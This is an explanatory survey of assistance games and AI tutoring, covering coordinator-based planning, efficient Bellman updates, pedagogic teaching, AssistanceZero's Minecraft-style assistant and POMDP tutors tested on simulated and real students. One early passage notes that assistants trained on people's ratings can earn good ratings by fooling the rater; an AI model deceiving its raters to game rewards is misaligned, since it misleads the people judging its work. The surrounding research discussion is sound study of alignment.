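At the start, the person sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot can't use the rewards as evidence while it plays, because they could reveal θ.

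In an assistance game, the robot has a fixed goal of maximizing the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. Sharing a reward function in this way is different from copying the person's wishes. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that they want coffee, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself.

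This assumption also changes the assistant's incentives. Many developers train assistants on people's ratings, and an assistant can earn a good rating by fooling the person who gives it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that an assistance game removes this incentive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's true goal and not on what the person thinks of the result. The game also gives the assistant a reason to ask questions when it is unsure.

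### An imagined coordinator

An assistance game is a decentralized POMDP, and general methods for those are far too slow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it easier by imagining a coordinator who directs both players. The coordinator sees everything that both of them can see, which means the physical state and all past actions, but not θ. Each step then works as follows:

1. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take.
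2. It gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".
3. The person looks up their own θ in the rule and takes that action.
4. The coordinator sees the action and rules out every θ for which the rule listed a different one.

If δ is the rule and a_H is the action that the person took, the last step is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a_H, and 0 otherwise

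The coordinator is a single agent that can't see everything, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state combines a physical state with a goal θ, so 50 physical states and 10 possible goals make 500 hidden states.

The coordinator needs to keep track of only the current physical state and the belief over θ. It can see the physical state, and the only hidden information is the person's private θ, which they receive once and which never changes. In a general decentralized POMDP, each player also has a growing list of private observations, so a coordinator would have to keep track of what every player might have seen.

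The pair also doesn't need an actual coordinator. If they agree on the plan beforehand, the robot and the person can each work out the coordinator's belief, because they see everything the coordinator would see. The model therefore doesn't need beliefs about beliefs.

The drawback is the number of rules. With 10 possible values of θ and four human actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, rules. At every step the coordinator chooses one of these rules and one of four robot actions, which gives it 4,194,304 choices. An eleventh value of θ would raise this to nearly 17 million.

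### Letting the person choose

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid listing the rules. A Bellman update is one round of value iteration.

A plan σ for the robot consists of its next action a_R and a follow-up plan for each action that the person might take. Write v(a_H) for the follow-up to a_H, and α_σ(s, θ) for the total reward the pair can expect if the robot follows σ in state s and the person's goal is θ. If the person follows the rule δ, the coordinator values the plan at

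Σ_θ b(θ) × [ R(s, θ) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, δ(θ), a_R, s′) α_v(δ(θ))(s′, θ) ]

Each θ has its own term in this sum, and the term for "soup" contains only the action that the rule lists for "soup". Changing what a person who wants a sandwich would do has no effect on it. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each θ taken separately, and the program can find each one directly:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_{a_H} Σₛ′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′, θ)

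With 10 goals and four human actions, this takes 40 comparisons for each robot plan and physical state, whereas before the coordinator had to consider over a million rules. The coordinator now chooses only which of the four actions the robot should take. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

The step works because the person knows both θ and the physical state. The planning program has the robot's response to each action, so it can calculate the person's best action. If the person were unsure about something too, their best action in one case would depend on what might be true in others, and the terms would no longer separate.

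The same update can allow for mistakes. If Q(a_H) stands for the sum after "max" in the last formula, the program can replace the highest value of Q with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each action:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ Σ_{a_H} P(a_H | Q) × Q(a_H)

The softmax choice rule is one way to set these probabilities, but any rule based on the values in Q will do.

Malik and colleagues tested the update in a cooking game. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn 1 point if they make the dish the person wants. The table gives the planning times for two ingredients, so each player has three possible actions.

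| Possible recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Time with the standard update | Time with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 6 min 35 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding ingredients was harder than adding recipes, because a plan needs a follow-up for every action the person might take. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

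Larger games, one with about 10 billion states, required approximate planners, and the modified update improved these too. In a game with five ingredients, one planner found nothing of value in an hour with the standard update. With the modified update, it reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, for five, six and seven ingredients. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, a planner based on random sampling averaged 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it, though both results varied a lot.

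With the update, computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of goals, but the remaining problem is still about as hard as solving a POMDP. The program also has to store a value for every θ, so this method doesn't work when there are too many goals to list.

### Why the person teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that teaching arises in an assistance game even though nothing in the game rewards the person for teaching or the robot for learning. A person and a robot make office supplies, and the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

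Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90 more.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gains 4.1 points on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on their own. In the best joint plan, everyone with a θ between about 0.446 and 0.554 makes one of each, whereas a person working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot knows this, so when the person makes two staples, it infers that θ is below about 0.446.

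The example also shows a problem with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. The person gains by breaking this assumption even if the robot relies on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break it.

In a grid-world test of the idea, a simulated person first steered the robot, and the robot then had to find rewards on its own. An expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teacher gave up some reward to visit other good areas too. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after watching the teacher than after watching the expert (p < 0.0001). It learned best if it expected the person to be fairly reliable but not perfect, because a robot that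 expects perfection can't distinguish between goals with the same best route.

In these demonstrations, the robot still took the person's actions at face value. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, add a robot that expects teaching. "Pedagogic" refers to a person who considers what the robot will learn from an action, and "pragmatic" to a robot that interprets the action with this in mind. The person follows the softmax choice rule, with values that depend on the robot's belief b:

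P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) × b(θ)

The two formulas depend on each other. The robot's new belief b′ depends on how likely the person was to choose the action, which depends on Q. Q, in turn, is the value of everything that follows, including what the robot will do once it holds b′. The solution is a pair of policies that are consistent with each other, and a program can find one by working backwards from the last step. The question-and-answer learner in the previous section avoids this circularity by assuming that the teacher plans for a literal learner.

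In one example, the person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. When the person waits, a literal robot learns little, but a pragmatic one infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and revises its belief.

Fisac and colleagues compared the two approaches in a kitchen with four recipes. In the literal pair, the person ignored what the robot might learn, and the robot expected the person to do so. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

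| Reliability of the person (β) | Literal pair | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little if the person chooses almost at random, but a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can do better than a perfect expert who doesn't teach. All of these results come from simulated people who behaved just as the robot expected.

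Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people. Each played four cooking games with a robot that expected teaching and four with one that didn't. The games had between two and five possible recipes. The difference in success was not significant over all the games (p = 0.08), but the robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

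The researchers had introduced one robot to the participants as a "student" and the other as an "observer", which may have affected the participants' ratings. Still, many said they had behaved the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without being prompted, at least in a game with two moves. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, and ten of the participants had a technical background.

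### Building a house from an unknown plan

The cooking games have only a handful of goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in the style of the block-building computer game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house, and an assistant that can't see it helps to build the house. The pair gains a point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and loses one for each change that takes it further away. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are usually available at once.

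The assistant can sometimes help while knowing very little about the goal. For example, almost any house needs a foundation, so the assistant can start digging once it sees the person mark the outline. It needs much more specific information to help with decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of how people build, so the assistant had an ordinary POMDP to solve, as in Fern and colleagues' model. When they trained the assistant with a standard reinforcement learning method, it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and lost points, and the shared reward also varied with the person's actions. They then rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing the right blocks, but it still built only about 7% of the house.

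Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. It works in four steps:

1. The network uses the history so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position.
2. It also predicts what the person will do next, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
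3. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of moves, and the assistant takes the action that looks best.
4. After playing, the program compares the predictions with the real plan, the person's actions and the rewards, and adjusts the network.

The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, counting air, so the network describes its belief with 11,000 probabilities, one for each type of block at each position, instead of one for each possible house. This leaves out how the blocks are related. The network can represent that each block in a wall is equally likely to be stone or wood, but not that all the blocks will match. Because the reward counts blocks one at a time, the separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block now. The network updates its predictions for the whole building after each new observation.

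In houses it had not seen, AssistanceZero built 27% of the structure. Together, the assistant and the simulated person completed about 80% of the house, with the person taking 158 actions. The simulated person working alone completed 71% and took 200 actions. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the benefit came from what the network had learned.

The choice of human model also affected how well the assistant did. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, including two that only tried to maximize reward. These two predicted real people's actions badly and completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Models that imitated recordings of people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning matched people's speed. Assistants trained with these combined models generally did best, and those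 trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst.

This result is a reason to be cautious about the softmax choice rule, because one of the two poor models approximates it. But learning a usable model didn't take much data, since the recordings came from only five people and 18 building sessions.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the best human model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what a person would build next. The other had the same training and was then fine-tuned on recordings of an expert assistant.

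| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated person needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict people | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned on an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a study, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided p < 0.05). Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

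This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work with real people and a very large number of goals. The comparison doesn't show that assistance games are better than current ways of training language models, because the fine-tuned assistant had little data and was not later trained on people's ratings. The task also fits the assumptions unusually well, since participants could see the exact plan and had no other goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to conversations, with one language model playing the user and another judging the result, but they have not tested this.

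AssistanceZero finds a good response to one model of how people behave. It doesn't compute how the person should act to get the most from the assistant, which was the coordinator's purpose.

### Learning to help over many rounds

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of finding good policies for both sides, and let each side learn its own. The person and the assistant play a short game repeatedly. In each round, the person sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant never sees θ, but unlike the robot in the original assistance game, it does see the reward.

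They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best pair of fixed policies) − (total reward the pair earned)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over all the rounds. With α = 1, the players would have to do nearly as well as this pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee this for every game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The highest α that an efficient algorithm can guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and their algorithms reach it. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed about 0.57 per round in the long run.

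The first of two steps is to find a good pair of policies without checking every pair. With 10 values of θ and four actions on each side, there are about 268 million pairs. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each action the person might take, and for any θ the person will use whichever entry suits them best. A new entry helps only if it beats the best one already on the list, so the same entry tends to help less the later it is added. Functions with this property are called submodular, and there are fast methods that reach at least 0.63 times their maximum.

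The second step is to get both sides to use the same pair of policies. The person works out a good joint plan from the values θ has taken so far, plays their own half of it, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant must adapt quickly when the plan does change. It learns separately how to respond to each of the person's actions, and needs to know only its own actions and the rewards.

With these algorithms, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from smaller factors. It grows only in proportion to T^(1/2) if the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy to the assistant through a sequence of actions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret would be about 32,000 points without the code and about 1,000 with it.

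The guarantee applies when the person and the AI both follow the algorithms. Real users won't recalculate a joint plan after every round, so the result is more useful as a measure of what a pair that did so could achieve. The guarantee also doesn't cover longer tasks with a single θ, which the original assistance game describes.

### Matching policies

The coordinator plans for both sides at once, so its solution is the best the person and the robot can do if they agree on everything before the person sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this isn't feasible in reality, because nobody can program the person. They suggest that the solution might still help train people to be better teachers.

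Fisac and colleagues give an example much like that of the robot and the person in the corridor. A person can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that the red button asks for the red object, but the opposite convention works just as well if both sides expect it. If the person uses one convention and the robot uses the other, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

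In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, a person can show the robot what they want by waiting. A sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. In the best joint plan, a person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. If both know the plan, the robot can tell from the waiting that the person wants a sandwich. A robot that doesn't know the plan could just as well conclude that the person is still thinking.

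They also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how the person behaves. In a game with three ingredients and four recipes, they paired simulated people who taught, or who worked as if alone, with robots that expected one or the other. The table shows how often each pairing made the right dish when the robot assumed that the person made no mistakes.

| How the simulated person acted | Robot expected teaching | Robot didn't expect teaching |
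|---|---|---|
| Taught, without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Taught, with some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Worked as if alone, without mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Worked as if alone, with some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

What the person did mattered far more than what the robot expected. This is probably because the most useful lessons in this game, such as making tomatoes for soup, mean the same thing to a literal robot as to one that expects to be taught. A mismatch did hurt one robot's performance. It expected a person who didn't teach and often made mistakes, and it succeeded only about 75% of the time with people who taught.

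So the pair needs no prior agreement when an action's ordinary effect already suggests its meaning. For arbitrary signals, they need another way to reach the same convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that people often settle on whichever option stands out, and suggest that robots should take this into account. AssistanceZero instead learns its conventions from recordings of people building houses. Breaking a block that is too high meant the same thing to the 16 people in the study as to the five in the recordings, but five people might not be enough for a task where habits differ more.

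## What changes when the AI teaches and the person learns?

In most of the models so far, a person knows something that an AI system has to find out. A tutoring system reverses these roles. In the word game, Peltola and colleagues could assume that the teacher calculates the machine's belief from the record of questions and answers. People don't learn by a known algorithm, so an AI teacher has to use a student's answers and mistakes to infer what the student knows.

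*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) shows why even a complete record isn't enough. Its tutor splits a topic, such as tariffs and sanctions, into subtopics. Each subtopic has a hidden threshold k, the number of successful exchanges the student needs to master it. If the student has mastered everything the subtopic builds on, the chance of a good answer in the nth exchange is n ÷ k, up to a maximum of 1.

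Suppose k is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and the student's first two answers are both good. This has probability 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 if k is 2, and 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 if k is 4, so the tutor should be 80% sure that the student has mastered the subtopic. Even though the tutor has seen the whole conversation, there is still a 20% chance that the student is only halfway to mastering it.

### Planning a lesson

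Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2011), in *Faster teaching by POMDP planning*, treat teaching as a POMDP whose hidden state is the student's knowledge. They published a longer version in 2016. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, partially replicated that version with simulated students.

In the first task, six letters stand for the numbers 0 to 5, and the student has to work out which is which from sums such as A + B = 3. The teacher has three kinds of action, with durations based on experiments with people:

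- an example, which shows a sum and its answer (7.0 seconds);
- a quiz, which asks for the answer but doesn't reveal it (6.6 seconds);
- a question with feedback, which asks for the answer and then reveals it (12.0 seconds).

The teacher tries to minimize the time until the student can pass a test. It can give an example, which can change what the student knows but gives the teacher no information, or a quiz, which shows the teacher what the student knows without changing it.

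To plan, the teacher needs a model of how the student learns. Rafferty and colleagues compared three:

1. **Memoryless:** the student holds one guess about all the letters. If an example contradicts it, the student switches to a random guess that fits that example, and may forget what earlier ones showed.
2. **With memory:** the new guess also has to fit recent examples.
3. **Continuous:** the student keeps a probability for every possible solution and rules out those that an example contradicts.

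All three allow for students who ignore an example or slip when they answer.

A smaller version shows how much the choice of model matters. Let A, B and C stand for 0, 1 and 2, in that order. There are six possible solutions, and the student starts with one of them at random. The teacher shows that A + B = 1, which fits two solutions. If the student ignores an example 15% of the time, the probability that they now have the right solution is

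1/6 + 0.85 × 4/6 × 1/2 = 0.45

The teacher then shows that A + C = 2. This raises the probability to 0.67 for a memoryless student and to 0.92 for one who remembers the first example. If the teacher instead asks the student for A + C, and the student answers at random 2% of the time, the correct answer raises the probability to 0.94, while an answer of 3 lowers it to less than 0.01.

The planner looks two or three actions ahead and then estimates the remaining cost as

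10 × (time for the cheapest action) × (1 − probability that the student has the right solution)

For a memoryless student, the second example lowers this estimate from 36 to 22 seconds, so it is well worth the 7 seconds it takes. A quiz leaves the estimate unchanged on average, because some answers would lower it and others would raise it. It is useful only if the answer affects what the teacher does next. Once the teacher is almost certain that the student has learned everything, another example barely lowers the estimate either, and the planner picks a quiz because it takes 0.4 seconds less.

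The table shows the median teaching time in Brückner and Nioche's simulations. They stopped a lesson after 120 actions if the student still hadn't passed.

| Teacher | Memoryless student | Student with memory | Continuous student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 937 s | 111 s | 69 s |
| Most informative examples | 462 s | 42 s | 42 s |
| Planner with the memoryless model | 313 s | 63 s | 42 s |
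| Planner with the memory model | 466 s | 42 s | 42 s |
| Planner with the continuous model | 795 s | 42 s | 42 s |

With the right model, planning cut teaching time by 62% for students with memory and by 39% for continuous students, compared with random teaching. But a teacher that always showed the most informative example, without checking what the student had understood, was just as fast, so the benefit for these students came from good examples.

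The choice of model mattered much more for the memoryless student. The planner with the continuous model overestimated this student and failed to teach them in 96% of lessons, compared with 22% for the planner with the right model. The first planner's median time works out to 7 examples and 113 quizzes. The student took a test after every three actions and kept failing, but the planner didn't use the test results to revise its belief about the student.

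In the second task, students learn a rule about the numbers from 1 to 100, such as "multiples of 7" or "from 64 to 83". The 2016 article reported that planning was much better than choosing the most informative examples, but Brückner and Nioche found no clear advantage. For the range from 64 to 83 and a student with memory, teaching with the most informative examples took 12 seconds in their simulations, compared with 230 seconds in the original simulations.

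The original study also involved teaching real people. Brückner and Nioche infer from it that most of them learned the concepts, so the memoryless model probably underestimates how well people learn.

### When the teacher joins in

Some skills need a partner, such as turning a large table around together. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *COACH*, model a robot that teaches such a skill by doing the task with the student. The hidden state is the student's current policy, while both can see the state of the task. If one assumes a rule for how the student's policy changes with experience, this two-player game becomes a POMDP for the robot. Its reward at each step is

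D(φ, φ*) − D(φ′, φ*) − ω × cost

where φ and φ′ are the student's policies before and after the step, φ* is the policy to be learned, D measures the distance between two policies, and ω sets how much the cost of teaching matters. The robot therefore gets no reward for completing the task itself. In an assistance game, by contrast, a capable robot might do best by doing everything.

A person's whole policy is too complicated to track, so Yu and colleagues divide the task into sub-skills. They borrow a formula from educational testing for the probability that the student has mastered a sub-skill:

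P = σ(α − β)

Here, α is the student's proficiency, β is the difficulty of the sub-skill, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the word game. The robot estimates α by comparing the student's results with an expert's. It then practises the sub-skill for which it expects the largest increase in P. It plans only one step ahead, partly because model errors would do more damage in a longer plan.

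In the very simple model of learning, α changes randomly and is as likely to fall as to rise. Because of the shape of σ, the robot still expects progress on weak skills. If the change has a variance of 1, a P of 0.2 rises to about 0.24 on average, a P of 0.5 stays the same, and a P of 0.8 falls to about 0.76. The robot therefore prefers weak sub-skills, especially those where the student's results have been changing.

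Yu and colleagues first tested this with 20 people in Overcooked. Each person played five training games with one of three teachers and then one game with a new partner. The fully assistive teacher played as well as it could given what the student could do at the start. The student-aware teacher chose sub-skills as described above and left part of the work to the student. The third teacher acted at random.

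One efficient strategy, which nobody knew at first, was to put several onions on the middle table, walk around to the pot, and pick them up from there. Only 17% of the students with the fully assistive teacher discovered it (probably one person, given the group's size), while most students with the other two teachers did.

With the new partner, students of the student-aware teacher scored higher than those of the fully assistive teacher (one-sided p = 0.001) and the random one (p = 0.03). Students of the fully assistive teacher did even worse than those of the random one. They had contributed during training, earning about the same share of the reward as students of the student-aware teacher. Yu and colleagues conclude that these students had no reason to explore, because their partner made up for whatever they did.

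In a second experiment, 21 people tilted a board together with a real robot to roll a ball out of a maze. The sub-skills were leading and following. After 20 rounds, students of the student-aware teacher had improved more than those of the random teacher (one-sided p = 0.039). Their advantage over students of the fully assistive teacher was not significant (p = 0.069). So the evidence that too much help hinders learning comes mainly from the cooking game, which had six or seven people per group.

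Students also differed considerably in the maze. Seventeen of the 21 preferred to lead and four preferred to follow. After six trials to estimate one student's proficiency, the robot used ten trials for leading and four for following, because the student was improving faster at leading. Another student, whose teacher chose sub-skills at random, found following the robot too hard and gave up.

### Working out what a student needs

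A teacher may also not know what the student is trying to do or how much they can see. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated learners to test whether it helps to infer both before teaching. Each learner's goal is to open a door of one of four colours, and it first has to find the matching key. It can see an area of three by three squares, five by five squares, or the whole map.

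The teacher watches the learner on a small map and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal and field of view. It then picks a demonstration on a larger map with nine rooms. The teacher's score is the learner's reward minus a penalty that grows with the demonstration's length. Showing everything therefore incurs a large penalty, and showing the wrong key does not help the learner.

Grislain and colleagues compared two adaptive teachers. One knew exactly how learners choose their moves. The other assumed that learners head almost perfectly towards any object they have located and otherwise explore at random. The learners actually explored systematically.

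| Teacher | 3 × 3 view | 5 × 5 view | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, exact model, full episode | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive, approximate model, full episode | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive, exact model, first 10 moves | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive, approximate model, first 10 moves | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Not adaptive, best demonstration on average | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

After watching a full episode, both adaptive teachers did much better than the non-adaptive one with learners who could see little of the map. Adapting helped less when the learner could see the whole map, because any demonstration was enough.

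With only ten moves to go on, the approximate model did worse than using no model for all three types of learner. Its average score was 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the non-adaptive teacher. Its inferences were too confident for so little evidence, like those of an assistant that sets β too high. So a tutor that has just met a student may do better to start with a lesson that suits most people and adapt later.

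### Tutors for real students

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a tutor that plans with an explicit model of the student, run in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a POMDP planner chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

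A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not and each answer as right or wrong. This would have failed here, because students rarely solve a programming problem on the first attempt, often just because of a typing error. Chung and colleagues' planner instead estimates three hidden quantities for each student: initial performance, the highest level they could reach by doing all the problems, and how fast they learn. It works as follows:

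1. A model trained on data from an earlier pilot study predicts the starting values from a survey and, where available, results in earlier parts of the course.
2. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student needed and how good their conversation with the chatbot was. Asking what a line of code does is a better sign than asking for the answer.
3. A particle filter updates the belief about the three quantities.
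4. The planner simulates many sequences of problems, picks the one with the best outcome and sets its first problem.

Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, leaving out those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. In a written exam without AI, students with the planner scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed order. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the average student with the planner did better than about 56% of those with the fixed order. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that equate this gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that is hard to interpret for a course that lasted five months.

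This is good evidence that choosing problems adaptively helps. It doesn't directly test the POMDP, because the comparison was with a fixed order rather than a simpler adaptive rule. Chung and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the gains came because students were more engaged, and a cruder model might have achieved that too.

Other recent tutors have mostly taught simulated students. Tio and colleagues use a small trained policy to decide which subtopic comes next, while a language model asks the questions and judges the answers. This combination brought more students to full mastery, in fewer turns, than leading language models working alone. However, their simulated students can't learn a subtopic before its prerequisites, which favours a tutor that plans around prerequisites. *Personalized Learning Path Planning with Goal-Driven Learner State Modeling* (2025) adds the student's objectives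 and motivation to the state, which a language model updates as the student learns.

Many AI tutors have no separate estimate of what the student knows. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the state is the conversation so far, and the tutor learns by trial and error with a language model that plays the student. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a model of the student only in training, to predict which tutor replies will lead the student to a correct answer. The paper proposes testing with real students as the next step.

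*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) explains that training for the next reply alone isn't enough, because withholding an answer looks unhelpful at first but helps the student later. It also warns that language models told to act confused make unconvincing mistakes and learn unnaturally well. An explicit model of the student doesn't guarantee good teaching. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) argues that such a model should be judged by whether its estimate of the student changes what the tutor does.

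### Which restrictions still hold

The restrictions that made it easier for a machine to learn from a person don't all survive the reversal.

| Restriction | When the AI teaches |
|---|---|
| No physical state | Holds for letters and numbers, but not for the ball maze |
| Each side sees every action | Holds for what students type, but not for what they read or notice |
| Strict turns | Holds for quizzes, but not when both are tilting the same board |
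| The teacher knows the target, and it is fixed | Usually holds, unless the AI first has to find out what the student wants |
| The teacher knows the learning rule | Fails |
| Nesting stops at a stated level | Holds, because the AI models what the student knows but not what the student thinks of the AI |
| One shared reward | Often fails, because the student may just want the answer |

If the student's learning rule is unknown, the teacher's problem is a POMDP instead of an MDP. It is still far smaller than an interactive POMDP, because in these models the student changes with each lesson but does not plan around the teacher.

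Real students may well do so. The chatbot in Taipei was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. A student who notices this could submit a few careless attempts to get the answer, and a tutor that counted them as honest failures would underestimate the student. Counting only serious attempts reduces this problem, but to predict the careless ones, the tutor would need a model of what the student believes about the tutor.

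## What happens when the person does not fit the model?

The models of a teacher and a learner are small because they make assumptions about the person, any of which can fail with real people. The person may not be trying to teach, may not see what the assistant sees, may reject good advice, or may want something quite different. Some of these mismatches can be handled by adding just one hidden variable to the model, but others make the problem a hard game again.

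### Seeing a lesson where there is none

In Peltola and colleagues' word game, a teacher-aware learner did badly with a naive teacher. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this error with the opposite one, in which a robot takes a teacher's actions at face value.

Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person walk to a goal. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who only wants to reach the goal, takes the two routes equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

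The person takes the pavement. A literal robot that started with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is off limits now raises it to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A pragmatic robot, which expects to be taught, becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher who could have crossed it would have done so. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the robot's new belief depends on the whole policy it attributes to the person, so the same action can lead to very different conclusions.

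To put a value on these beliefs, say that a shortcut across the grass later earns the pair 3 points if the grass is fine and loses them 1 point if it isn't. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut and the pragmatic robot doesn't. If the grass is fine half the time, the average results are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic person** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
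| **Literal person** | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both sides share the payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. The proof first shows that a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person chooses actions to help a literal robot. It then shows that a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal person.

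They conclude that it may be safer to build literal robots. But the two pairs in the proof contain different people, so part of the gap comes from the person rather than the robot's mistake. In the example, the literal robot loses 0.5 points compared with the right robot when the person is teaching, while the pragmatic robot loses only 0.25 when the person is not, so the pragmatic robot would be the better choice if more than a third of people teach.

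The stronger argument for literal robots comes from data. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The second group often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

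As expected, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with the first group than the literal robot was with the second. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where people behaved exactly as the model assumed.

Part of the explanation is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

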